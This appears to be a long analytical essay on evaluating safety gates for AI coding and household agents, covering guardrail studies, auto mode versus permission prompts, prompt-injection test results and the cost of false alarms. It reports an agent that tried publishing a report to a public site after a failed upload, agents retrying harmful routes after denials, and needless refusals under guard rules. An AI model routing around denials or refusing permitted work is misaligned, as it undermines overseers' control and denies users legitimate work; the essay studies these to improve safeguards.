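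In every arm, the evaluator should score the whole run, not the moment of rejection. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent that had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The simulator did not allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the gate rated the risk at 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, and let the action through. The run failed its safety check, but an evaluator who counted rejections would have credited the gate with preventing the harm.

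### Four models under three levels of control

Zhao and colleagues tested gates that rely on a "world model", here a language model that predicts the outcome of a proposed action. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate obtained a prediction for each eligible action. If the predicted risk was too high, the gate blocked the action and prompted the agent for a revised one.

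Four models acted as the agent in two environments, office-style digital workflows and household tasks. The workflow safety score, out of 100, measures how well the agent kept to the tools, data and information flows it was allowed to use. The household figure is the percentage of runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks. Each cell lists the results with no predictions, with optional advice and with the gate, in that order.

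| Acting model | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

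In the workflows, the gate raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points. Task completion fell by 8 points for GLM and 5 for Terra, and hardly at all for the other two. The household results were much less consistent. Safe success rose sharply for Gemini, fell for GLM and barely changed for the other two.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without predictions three times on the workflows, as a baseline for different predictors, and it scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's workflow gain of 2.7 points is not much bigger than that 2-point spread. Terra never used the advice tool on the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the tool was available. Mentioning an extra tool may have hurt its performance, but chance seems more likely.

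Even Gemini's 13-point gain on the household tasks is doubtful. The published percentages fit 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without predictions, and 31 in 94 with the gate. If the gated arm did have 63 fewer scored runs, the two percentages do not cover the same tasks. If all the missing runs had failed, the gated arm would have had 31 safe successes in 157 runs, and the gate would have made almost no difference.

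The system also used far more computing with the gate. Token use (roughly, the amount of text the models read and write) rose 6.3-fold on the workflows, from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, and 3.2-fold on the household tasks. Each check and revision required sending the models the history and the policies again.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that giving predictions more influence does not reliably improve safety. That is true of their results as a whole, but on the workflows, the gate compares more favourably with no predictions than this conclusion suggests.

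*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 400 scenarios and four models, or 1,600 runs per arm. Agents took an unsafe action in 10.6% of runs without a guardrail. The rate fell to 8.1% with a guardrail that read only the agent's text, 7.7% with one that checked tool calls before they ran, and 7.1% with an added step in which the agent revised its plan. Task completion was 70% to 71% in every arm, although a chart in the same paper shows 34% to 38%.

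On average, the text-only guardrail did about as well as the one that saw the tool calls, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the results differed greatly between models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the text cut unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking tool calls cut them only to 6.8%. Verma and colleagues explain that when this model refuses in words, it usually does not make the call either. With GPT-5.2, checking tool calls worked better, with an unsafe-action rate of 5.2%, against 7.2% for reading the text. Comparing one model with and without a gate is therefore weak evidence of how the gate would work on another model.

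### When the worst gate gets the best safety score

Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions, to see whether the gate's benefit depended on their content. These are the main results for Qwen on the workflows:

| Prediction supplied | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None (no gate) | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
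| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |

When its predictions are inverted, the gate blocks actions predicted to be safe and allows those predicted to be risky. The inverted gate still got the highest safety score. Most actions are harmless, so the agent could do hardly anything and therefore broke few rules. With Gemini, the inverted gate scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion.

Four of the five ways in which Zhao and colleagues corrupted predictions changed only the explanation and advice the agent received. They left the gate's risk judgement alone, so the gate could still block the right actions. These four measure the value of a good explanation after a denial. The test therefore does not quite establish Zhao and colleagues' claim that agents must not be using the predictions' content faithfully because safety gains survive corruption. For Qwen and GLM, unrelated text raised the safety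 score and lowered completion, while for Gemini it lowered both.

Inversion changes the gate's verdicts, but it also makes the gate block far more than normal, so it is not a placebo. A fair placebo would block at random, as often as the normal gate does, and the study did not include one. The best sign that content matters is that Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with normal predictions to 82.4 with sandbox evidence, and its completion also rose slightly.

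### Sorting runs into helped, unaffected and harmed

An average can hide runs that a guard made worse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, looked for these runs individually. AgentGuard gives a coding agent written rules, learned from past failures, before the agent acts. It cannot reject anything, but the same evaluation method would work for a gate.

In one test, Claude Code attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained a planted trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that avoided the trap and completed all the legitimate work rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Needless refusals rose from 0% to 19.3%.

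Three reviewers then sorted the 300 guarded runs by what the rules had changed:

| Effect | Runs |
|---|---|
| Beneficial: safer, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Beneficial: safer, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| Neutral | 139 |
| Adverse: legitimate work lost, no safety gain | 25 |
| Adverse: less safe | 6 |
| Adverse: less safe and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The rules helped in 129 runs, made no difference in 139 and made things worse in 32. The reviewers judged that 129 runs became safer and 7 less safe, a net gain of 122, which is close to the drop of 127 in the number of abnormal runs. They could not have worked out this breakdown from the totals alone.

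Deciding what would have happened without the rules depends on judgement, because no unguarded run exactly matches a guarded one. Without the rules, 74 of the 100 tasks showed abnormal behaviour. If a task counted as abnormal when at least one of its three runs went wrong, then all 207 abnormal runs came from 222 attempts at those 74 tasks, and the agent went wrong nearly every time it tried one. A reviewer could therefore be fairly confident about what would have happened. The reviewers agreed well with each other, but they could see which runs had the rules, and this may have made them more generous.

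Every task in the test had a trap, but most tasks in ordinary work have none, so a guard would help far fewer than 43% of runs there.

### Comparing a gate with one that makes no errors

In a test, researchers know which proposals are hazards, so they can simulate a perfect gate and see how much a real one could improve. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for an agent's long-term memory. Their system hides anything the agent picks up from outside, such as the text of an email, from the agent until a gate confirms the exact content. They kept the memory system the same and changed only the gate.

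Each cell shows a usefulness score out of 100, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The usefulness score is the harmonic mean of the scores on seven kinds of task, so failing at one kind lowers it a lot.

| Gate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 96 / 0% | 91 / 10% | 90 / 10% | 86 / 0% |
| Makes no errors | 96 / 0% | 91 / 0% | 90 / 0% | 86 / 0% |
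| The agent's own model | 90 / 0% | 87 / 0% | 89 / 0% | 79 / 0% |
| A small model (Qwen-3.5-4B) | 77 / 0% | 78 / 0% | 50 / 0% | 80 / 0% |

The difference between the top two rows is the most that any gate's verdicts could lower the attack success rate in this test. It is 10 percentage points for GLM and Kimi, and zero for Sonnet and GPT-5.4, where no attack succeeded even when the gate accepted everything. The rest of the memory system was already stopping nearly all attacks.

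Comparing a real gate with the error-free one shows the effect of the real gate's mistakes. The small model rejected 32% of harmless requests when it guarded Kimi, and usefulness fell from 90 to 50. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, a fallible gate could only make the agent less useful in this test.

These models may still need the gate. Other configurations in the study had 20 attack cases each. If these did too, 10% is two attacks, and by the rule of three, zero successful attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to 15%. Jiang and colleagues also leave attacks tailored to the gate's verifier for future work.

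### Auto mode compared with human approval

For most Claude Code users, the alternative to auto mode is a prompt asking for their approval, rather than no checks at all. Anthropic therefore compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

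Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the testers disagreed on 806 commands. Auto mode caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that auto mode approved, so chance cannot explain the difference. Requiring both to approve a command would have caught only 6 more than the 937 auto mode caught alone, and 110, about one in ten, would still have got through.

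Fatigue accounts for part of the gap. Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The test measured only recall. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode or the testers in this experiment, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers may also have been careless because they were working in a test environment, with no code or customers of their own to lose. A developer with access to a live database might read the prompts more closely. The dangerous commands did not run, so the experiment did not measure how many would have done damage or how much harm auto mode prevents. It is still strong evidence that, in that setting, auto mode catches more of the obviously dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts do.

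### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

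These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so a difference in how many sessions were flagged could produce the whole gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 24. If it flagged a total of 381 sessions in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag. A denial by the classifier might well be one trigger, and only auto mode produces such denials.

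Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand. If users followed that advice, manual sessions had more opportunities for production-level damage, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions probably run longer, so each has more chances to go wrong.

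"Manual approval" is also a loose description, because many users let broad classes of commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from actions nobody reviewed.

The grading adds more uncertainty. The grading model had to rate how explicitly a user had asked for something, and a user who approves a prompt has arguably asked for the action. If the model counted approval as a request, it undercounted unrequested harm in the manual sessions. Anthropic reports neither a check of these grades against human ones nor the session counts needed to calculate a margin of error.

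The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, and it is in the same direction as the result of the experiment with testers. Together, these findings make it likely that auto mode is at least as safe as permission prompts as people actually use them. They do not show that switching to auto mode would cut serious harm by 62%, as the two percentages would imply if the groups were comparable. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by making auto mode the default for a random half of users first, then grading a random sample of all sessions in both halves.

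### Separating the gate from the model

Comparing different products with their gates on can also be misleading. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran each product with and without its gate. The percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts. The 0.09% for Claude is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models.

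| Product | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average of three newest Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

On this test, Codex's Auto-review lowered the attack success rate by 13.2 percentage points and Anthropic's auto mode lowered it by 0.09, so OpenAI's gate prevented many more successful attacks. Auto mode looks far better in the right-hand column, but most of that difference comes from the models, since Claude without a gate did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one.

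Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so it would also be wrong to conclude that Auto-review is the better gate. Comparing the gates would require testing each one with both models, which Trajectory Labs did not do.

The conditions with and without a gate differ in more than the gate's verdicts. Codex's Full Access mode, the condition without a gate, removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the fall from 19.03% to 5.83% is the combined effect of having both. Auto mode's result likewise includes the effect of the probe that warns the agent about suspicious content.

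The attacks may also have been harder for one company's models than for the other's. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Anthropic points out that this made the attacks new to every model tested, but its newer models may have defences against attacks that worked on Opus 4.7. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

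A score of zero on 72 scenarios did not rule out successful attacks in other scenarios. After Anthropic published these results, Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation. Later the same month, he relayed a security researcher's claim to have found an attack that usually succeeds against Claude Code in auto mode.

### How agents and people respond to a gate

An agent that meets a denial may look for another way to do the same thing. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which auto mode blocked. The upload failed because of a technical fault, but an agent could react to a denial in the same way.

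Persistence weakens a gate more than its recall suggests. Let r be the gate's recall on each attempt and q the chance that the agent tries another harmful route after a denial. If each attempt is independent and there is no limit on the number of attempts:

chance that the harm eventually gets through = (1 − r) / (1 − r × q)

With a recall of 83%, the results are:

| Chance of trying again after a denial | Harm gets through, no limit on attempts | Harm gets through, run stops after three denials |
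|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 29% | 27% |
| 90% | 67% | 39% |

A limit on the number of denials, like the one in auto mode, matters most when an agent keeps trying after it is denied. OpenAI also stops a Codex run after repeated denials. The figures are too pessimistic if the gate recognises the aim behind each new attempt, and too optimistic if the agent learns from the denial messages how to get past the gate.

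After a denial, the agent's next attempt is often harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex uses the reviewer's reasons to find an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the denials it receives. Such a denial prevents the harm and still lets the agent finish its work, but an evaluator who counts the rejected action as a lost task would miss this.

Users also adapt to a gate. OpenAI found that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, or write rules that let any command starting with "python" run outside the sandbox. A gate that asks for approval too often can leave these users with less protection than a more lenient gate would. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off altogether. For an engineer who would otherwise have turned them off, the fair comparison is between auto mode and no gate, which shows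 a larger benefit than comparing auto mode with manual approval.

A less annoying gate can also encourage people to take more risk. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode, and Anthropic says auto mode makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours. Among Anthropic's business customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although they may already have been more productive.

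Total harm is the amount of work multiplied by the harm per unit of work. Suppose, generously, that auto mode cut the rate of serious harm from 6.3% of sessions to 2.4%. Users would have to run 2.6 times as many equally risky sessions to cancel the benefit, far more than a 25% increase in work. The greater danger is that they give the agent riskier work, such as tasks that need access to a production database, which they would never have allowed while approving each step themselves.

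An experiment that assigns tasks at random cannot detect whether a gate changes the work users give their agents, because the evaluator has already chosen that work. The evaluator would have to assign users at random to work with or without the gate, follow them long enough for their habits to change, and count the harm from everything their agents do, including work the users would not have given them without the gate.

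## When the false alarms are worth their cost

In the running example, 2,850 of the 3,000 rejections are false alarms. The gate may still be worth having, because missing a hazard can do far more harm than rejecting something harmless. It is easy to calculate how much worse a miss must be to justify the gate, but much harder to estimate the harm from each kind of error.

### From two costs to a threshold

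Suppose a gate can estimate the probability p that a proposal is a hazard. Let M be the cost of allowing a hazard and F the cost of rejecting a harmless proposal. Rejecting the proposal avoids an expected loss of p × M but brings an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, so it is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same threshold for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 10%. If it is as bad as 99, the threshold is 1%. Rejecting proposals just above a 1% threshold is the right choice even though about 99 in 100 of them are harmless.

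### Net benefit

Many gates return only a yes or no. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to judge such decisions by their consequences in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which dealt with medical prediction models. Their measure counts the hazards caught and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = base rate × recall − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × (F / M)

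Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this calculation to the accounts of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the ratio F / M as the exchange rate. A gate should have a higher net benefit than allowing everything, which has a net benefit of zero, and than rejecting everything, which catches every hazard but also stops all harmless work.

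For the running example, the net benefit per 10,000 proposals, in hazards caught, is:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Allow everything | Use the gate | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −135 | −797 |
| 50 | 0 | 93 | −11 |
| 100 | 0 | 122 | 87 |
| 500 | 0 | 144 | 165 |

The gate catches 150 hazards and raises 2,850 false alarms, so it is better than no gate if a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm (2,850 / 150). Rejecting everything would catch the other 35 hazards but add 6,965 false alarms, so the gate is better than that policy if a miss is less than 199 times as harmful as a false alarm (6,965 / 35). Between 19 and 199, the gate is the best of the three options.

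At a cost ratio of 19, the rejection threshold is 5%, which is the gate's precision. At a ratio of 199, it is 0.5%, the share of allowed proposals that are hazards. An operator can therefore estimate both limits from an audit, but only roughly. The earlier audit of 600 proposals would put the lower limit at about 10 to 41 and the upper limit at about 55 to well over 1,000.

Some evaluators don't state how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and instead choose the setting that maximises recall minus the false-alarm rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn explain that this amounts to setting the threshold equal to the base rate. In the running example, that would mean assuming that one miss is as bad as 53 false alarms. In their heart disease data, a cut-off chosen this way soon did worse than treating everyone or treating no one as a doctor's own threshold moved away from the base rate.

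The limit of 19 counts every rejected hazard as a prevented harm, including hazards that would have done no damage. In the earlier calculation of harm, the 3,000 rejections prevented a net 25 harms. On that basis, the gate is worth keeping only if one harm is more than 114 times as bad as the ordinary losses, such as delay, from one false alarm (2,850 / 25). An operator who thinks a harm is 60 times as bad as a false alarm would keep the gate under the first limit but scrap it under the second.

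Vickers and colleagues make a similar adjustment in medicine. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, the operator needs to be more certain that a proposal is a hazard when rejections prevent harm less often.

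### What a false alarm costs

Wasted time is often the easiest downside of false alarms to estimate. If each false alarm in the running example wastes five minutes, the total is about 238 hours, or 95 minutes for each hazard caught and 9.5 hours for each net harm prevented. Most companies would spend 9.5 hours to save a production database, but a scratch file wouldn't be worth that much time.

Five minutes may be far too low an estimate of the time lost to a false alarm. An agent that stops at midnight to ask for approval may sit idle until morning. Some users abandon the task, and the log records only the rejection. A biology teacher whose legitimate question triggers a filter gets a weaker answer or none.

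Reviewers also spend time on alarms that turn out to be correct. OpenAI includes this cost in its argument for precision in automated code review. Its reviewer reads pull requests and comments on possible bugs. It cannot block anything, so it is not a gate, but its false alarms also take up people's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, value a comment as follows:

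value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

At the running example's 5% precision, the benefit of a correct alarm has to outweigh 19 false alarms and 20 human checks. Authors changed their code after 46% of the comments that OpenAI's code reviewer made on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on those written by people. If those shares are close to the reviewer's precision, the benefit of a correct comment has to outweigh only about one false alarm and two checks.

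The share of comments that authors act on is an imperfect substitute for precision. An author may ignore a correct comment, or make a pointless change just to satisfy the reviewer. A comment can also be correct but worthless, such as one about a typo in a private research notebook.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted "modestly reduced recall" to get this precision. They do not report how many bugs the deployed reviewer misses, and their recall tests cover only bugs that people had already found. Their main reason for the trade is that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of it, and the better evidence comes from hospitals.

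### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages, but the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

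Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Staff who hear this many alarms can stop noticing them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. False alarms had made the correct ones less useful, and estimating the harm from each false alarm separately leaves out this effect.

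Nurses can be slow to respond for other reasons. *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises an analysis of 551 hours of video from a children's hospital, in which 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. The nurses' adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. When fewer than one alarm in 200 requires action, a nurse who finishes another task first may be making a sensible choice, though the delay will occasionally be disastrous.

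*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested what makes clinicians ignore computer alerts. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians who received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If the extra reminders caused this drop, going from three reminders to four would reduce the total number accepted, because four reminders at 70% of the previous acceptance rate yield only as many acceptances as 2.8 at the full rate. The median was already 3.2 reminders per visit.

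The study compared clinicians rather than running an experiment, so other differences in their work may explain part of the drop. Accepting a reminder is also not always the right decision. Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians tired of a new reminder over the following months, whereas Anthropic's paid testers became less careful within a single session. Repetition seemed to matter more, since acceptance fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. The operator of an AI gate might therefore reduce fatigue by grouping an agent's repeated requests into one prompt, without changing the gate's threshold.

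Not every alert system has this effect. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Of these studies, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some of the studies, staff had deliberately disabled the alarms. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a survey of more than 1,300 hospital workers in which 78% said nuisance alarms lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately.

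### How people route around a noisy gate

Claude Code's users do something similar when they write rules that let shell commands skip its permission prompts. About half of active command-line users have done this. Most of these rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

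In addition, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures cover prompts that ask a person to decide, so they do not measure how many people would bypass an automatic classifier. Users may also have had good reasons, such as working on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

Bypassing can reverse the ranking of two gates. Suppose the operator in the running example could replace the original gate with a narrower one, and users would route far fewer proposals around it:

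| Gate | Hazards caught with no bypassing | False alarms with no bypassing | Share of proposals that bypass it | Hazards actually caught | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 2,850 | 40% | 90 | 1,710 |
| Narrower | 120 | 600 | 5% | 114 | 570 |

If nobody bypassed either gate, the original gate would be better whenever a miss is more than 75 times as harmful as a false alarm. At these bypass rates, the narrower gate catches more hazards and raises fewer false alarms, so it is better however harmful a miss is. This assumes that hazards are as common among proposals that bypass the gate as among those that go through it. If the people who switch the gate off do riskier work than others, the original gate looks even worse.

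The operator could forbid bypassing, but some users would then move to a tool with no gate at all.

### When low precision is acceptable

Frequent false alarms can be acceptable if each one causes little disruption. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to continue, so Anthropic describes the disruption as a single retry. It says even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would seriously disrupt long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

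With the running example's figures, if a retry wastes 30 seconds, the gate is worth having when a harm is worse than losing 57 minutes. If each false alarm ended a session and lost an hour of work, a harm would have to be worse than losing 114 hours. An operator can therefore make a gate more worthwhile by making rejections easier to recover from, without changing any of the gate's verdicts.

OpenAI also accepts low precision when no person has to read the alarms. Trębacz and colleagues say that the automatic checks used to train a coding model can be over-sensitive. But a model trained to satisfy such checks may learn from the false alarms to write overly cautious code, so OpenAI trains its deployed reviewer separately.

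The other argument for low precision is that a miss could be catastrophic. If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, it is right to reject a proposal with a one-in-a-million chance of being a hazard. The gate in the running example would then be too lenient, because rejecting everything is better once a miss is worse than 199 false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which is close to rejecting everything in that subject. The same reasoning would not justify blocking questions about cooking, so an operator should weigh misses against false alarms separately for each kind of proposal.

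The cost of the worst miss is often unknown, and it can determine the answer. Suppose 99 in every 100 misses cost as much as ten false alarms each, and the remaining one is a disaster:

| Cost of the disaster, in false alarms | Average cost of a miss | Best policy in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | Allow everything |
| 1,000 | 20 | Use the gate, but only just |
| 10,000 | 110 | Use the gate |
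| 100,000 | 1,010 | Reject everything |

Two people could agree on every error rate of a gate and still disagree about whether to use it, because no one can measure the harm from a disaster that has not happened.

Uncertainty about the worst case favours a strict gate only if the gate stops disasters. A gate that catches 81% of all hazards may still miss most of the disastrous ones if those come from skilled attackers. False alarms can also do severe harm, for instance if a filter delays vaccine research during an epidemic.

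### When the false alarm is the disaster

Drug approval is a useful test of the argument that high stakes justify a strict gate. For the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a miss is approving an ineffective drug, which statisticians call a Type I error, and a false alarm is rejecting an effective one, a Type II error.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used US data on death and disability to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. They measured harm per patient on a scale where 1 is as bad as death. For every disease, they set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07, the average severity of side effects from medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, given the treatments already available. They then calculated the trial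 size and approval rule that would minimise total expected harm, assuming half of candidate drugs work.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Trials conventionally limit this chance to 2.5%. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that this limit was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they examined and too lenient for the other five.

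The threshold formula gives the same pattern. For pancreatic cancer, F is 0.71 and M is 0.07, so the regulator should reject a drug only if the chance that it is ineffective exceeds 91%. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 42%. The gate should be more lenient for the deadlier disease because the worst harm comes from withholding a drug that works. High stakes therefore justify a strict gate only when a miss would cause the worst outcome.

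The exact percentages depend on rough assumptions, particularly the single figure for side effects, which would be far too low for a very toxic drug. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is a later version of the analysis, published in an economics journal. Regulators still treat the fixed error rate as central. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which can take prior evidence into account, but the first design approach in it is calibration to the Type I error rate, according to the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

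A gate's strictness also affects what people submit to it. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers a rule that gives an ineffective drug a 0.5% chance of approval after one trial. If approval were worth $100 billion, that chance would be worth $500 million, ten times the paper's estimate of the trial's cost, so a company could profit from testing a drug it did not believe in. A follow-up, *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), suggests the FDA might relax its standard for less lucrative drugs. An AI gate may face a similar problem, since a determined attacker will keep trying after a refusal while a user with a passing question gives up.

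### Who bears the costs

In medicine, the same patient risks both an unnecessary biopsy and an undetected cancer. Even so, patients have different thresholds for having a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues contrast a younger patient who has school-age children and wants to find any lethal cancer early with a patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

With an AI gate, the two costs often fall on different people. Suppose that they divide as follows, in invented units:

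| | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Ratio | Preferred policy in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 10 | 1 | 10 | Allow everything |
| Operator | 20 | 0.2 | 100 | Use the gate |
| Third parties | 70 | 0 | No limit | Reject everything |
| Everyone together | 100 | 1.2 | 83 | Use the gate |

Everyone in the table has a reasonable position. Total losses are lower with the gate, but comparing totals means assuming that time saved for users can make up for harm to strangers who never agreed to the risk. False alarms can also harm third parties, such as the customers of a company whose urgent security patch the gate blocks.

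The operator who sets the threshold may neglect harm to others. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece critical of the FDA, argues that regulators are too cautious because newspapers can identify the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". An AI company has a similar reason to be strict, since the news would cover a disaster involving its model but not a scientist who gave up on a blocked question. But it also has a commercial reason to be lenient, because it can lose customers frustrated by false alarms, and the strangers a lenient threshold puts at risk are not its customers.

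Operators can let users choose the threshold when the same users are harmed by misses and delayed by false alarms. OpenAI lets software teams adjust the balance of precision and recall in its code reviewer by writing instructions in the project. Auto mode gives users less freedom over its hard-deny rules. To take a forbidden action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Someone who could turn off a weapons filter, however, would be choosing the threshold for strangers, who would suffer most of the harm from a miss and save no time from having fewer false alarms.
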